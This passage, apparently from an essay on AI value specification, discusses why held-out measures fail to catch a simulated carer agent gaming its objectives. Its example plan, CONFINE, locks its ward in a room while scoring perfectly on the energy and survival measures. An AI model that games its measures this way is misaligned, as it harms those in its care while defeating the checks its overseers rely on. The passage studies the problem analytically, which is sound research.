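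The agents may also be unable to judge. The ward in the garden cannot compare two worlds. A more sophisticated ward could, but after seeing everything that happened in several worlds, it might want different things from the ward that lived in one of them. And a simulation that needs little enough compute to run many times might contain only a village-sized population, which is too small to show how a carer treats strangers.

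If the wards have interests of their own, the experimenters also take on an obligation. An agent that chooses a world to return to has grounds for complaint if the experimenters switch that world off.

### Held-out measures are proxies too

A held-out measure can expose a fault in the measure being tested only if it doesn't have the same fault. Suppose the designer trains the carer on energy and holds out steps lived. CONFINE scores perfectly on both, because it has no energy deviation and keeps the ward alive for all ten steps. Holding out the number of rooms would reveal the locked door, but a designer would choose that measure only after suspecting that the garden mattered.

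A held-out measure also becomes less useful each time the designer acts on it. If the designer keeps adjusting the training measure until the two agree, the held-out measure has helped to shape the target, and the next search may find plans that do well on both and badly in some other way. The designer can save one measure for a final check, but if the carer fails it and the designer makes another adjustment, that measure is no longer independent either.

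Even when a measure is independent of the one being optimised, a disagreement between them doesn't show which is right. A hedonist who thinks the number in the register is the ward's pleasure can accept every result of the twelve-plan search and still say the held-out measure is faulty. More runs of the simulation wouldn't help, because the hedonist and the designer expect the same numbers from it.
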